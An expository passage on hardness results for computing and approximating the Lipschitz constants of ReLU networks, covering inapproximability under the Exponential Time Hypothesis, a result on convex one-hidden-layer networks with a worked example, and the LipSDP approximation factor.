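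### What the hardness results rule out

A better algorithm could tighten a loose bound, but there are limits on what an efficient algorithm can guarantee. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, by Jordan and Dimakis, proves such a limit for p = 1 and p = ∞. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT can't be solved in less than exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network to within a factor of d^(1−c), for any c > 0, where d measures the size of the network. The worst-case error factor of any polynomial-time algorithm must therefore grow almost in proportion to network size.

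This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that the bound for ResNet-50 must be 40 orders of magnitude too large, and a fast method could still be accurate on particular networks, such as those trained with GloRo. Exact solvers such as LipMIP are also still possible, because their running time can be exponential.

GeoLIP's guarantee for p = ∞ doesn't contradict the theorem, because it applies only to networks with one hidden layer and is relative to the formal Lipschitz constant, not the true one.

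Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study a much simpler kind of network for p = 2, with one hidden layer of ReLUs, no biases, and output weights that all equal 1. The network's output is a convex function of its input, so its minimum is easy to find. Its Lipschitz constant, however, is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the hidden units' weight vectors.

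For example, suppose the weight vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0.5). The last two add up to (−1, 1.5), which has length 1.80, and no other subset has a longer sum. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1.80, while the product of layer norms is 1.5·√3, or about 2.60.

A network with n hidden units has 2^n possible on-off patterns, but an algorithm needs to check only those that some input can produce. For 100 hidden units, there are at most 9,902 such patterns with three inputs and almost 4 trillion with ten. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the power of n in the running time for finding the exact Lipschitz constant must grow with the number of inputs. This holds even if each hidden unit has at most nine nonzero weights, and also for the local constant on the unit ball.

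There is also a proven limit on approximation. Let η be the relative error the user will accept. Under the same assumption, no deterministic algorithm can run in time polynomial in both the network's size and 1/η, even allowing an extra factor that depends only on the number of inputs. Reducing the error therefore takes much more computation as inputs are added.

The result leaves two efficient options. Exact computation takes polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. Approximation to within a fixed error, such as 10 per cent, can be done in time polynomial in the network's size, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of inputs.

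LipSDP is a third option, with a coarser guarantee. In these networks, some input produces the worst on-off pattern, so the formal Lipschitz constant equals the true one. The factor of 1.25 that Wang and colleagues proved for LipSDP therefore applies to the true constant, whatever the input dimension.
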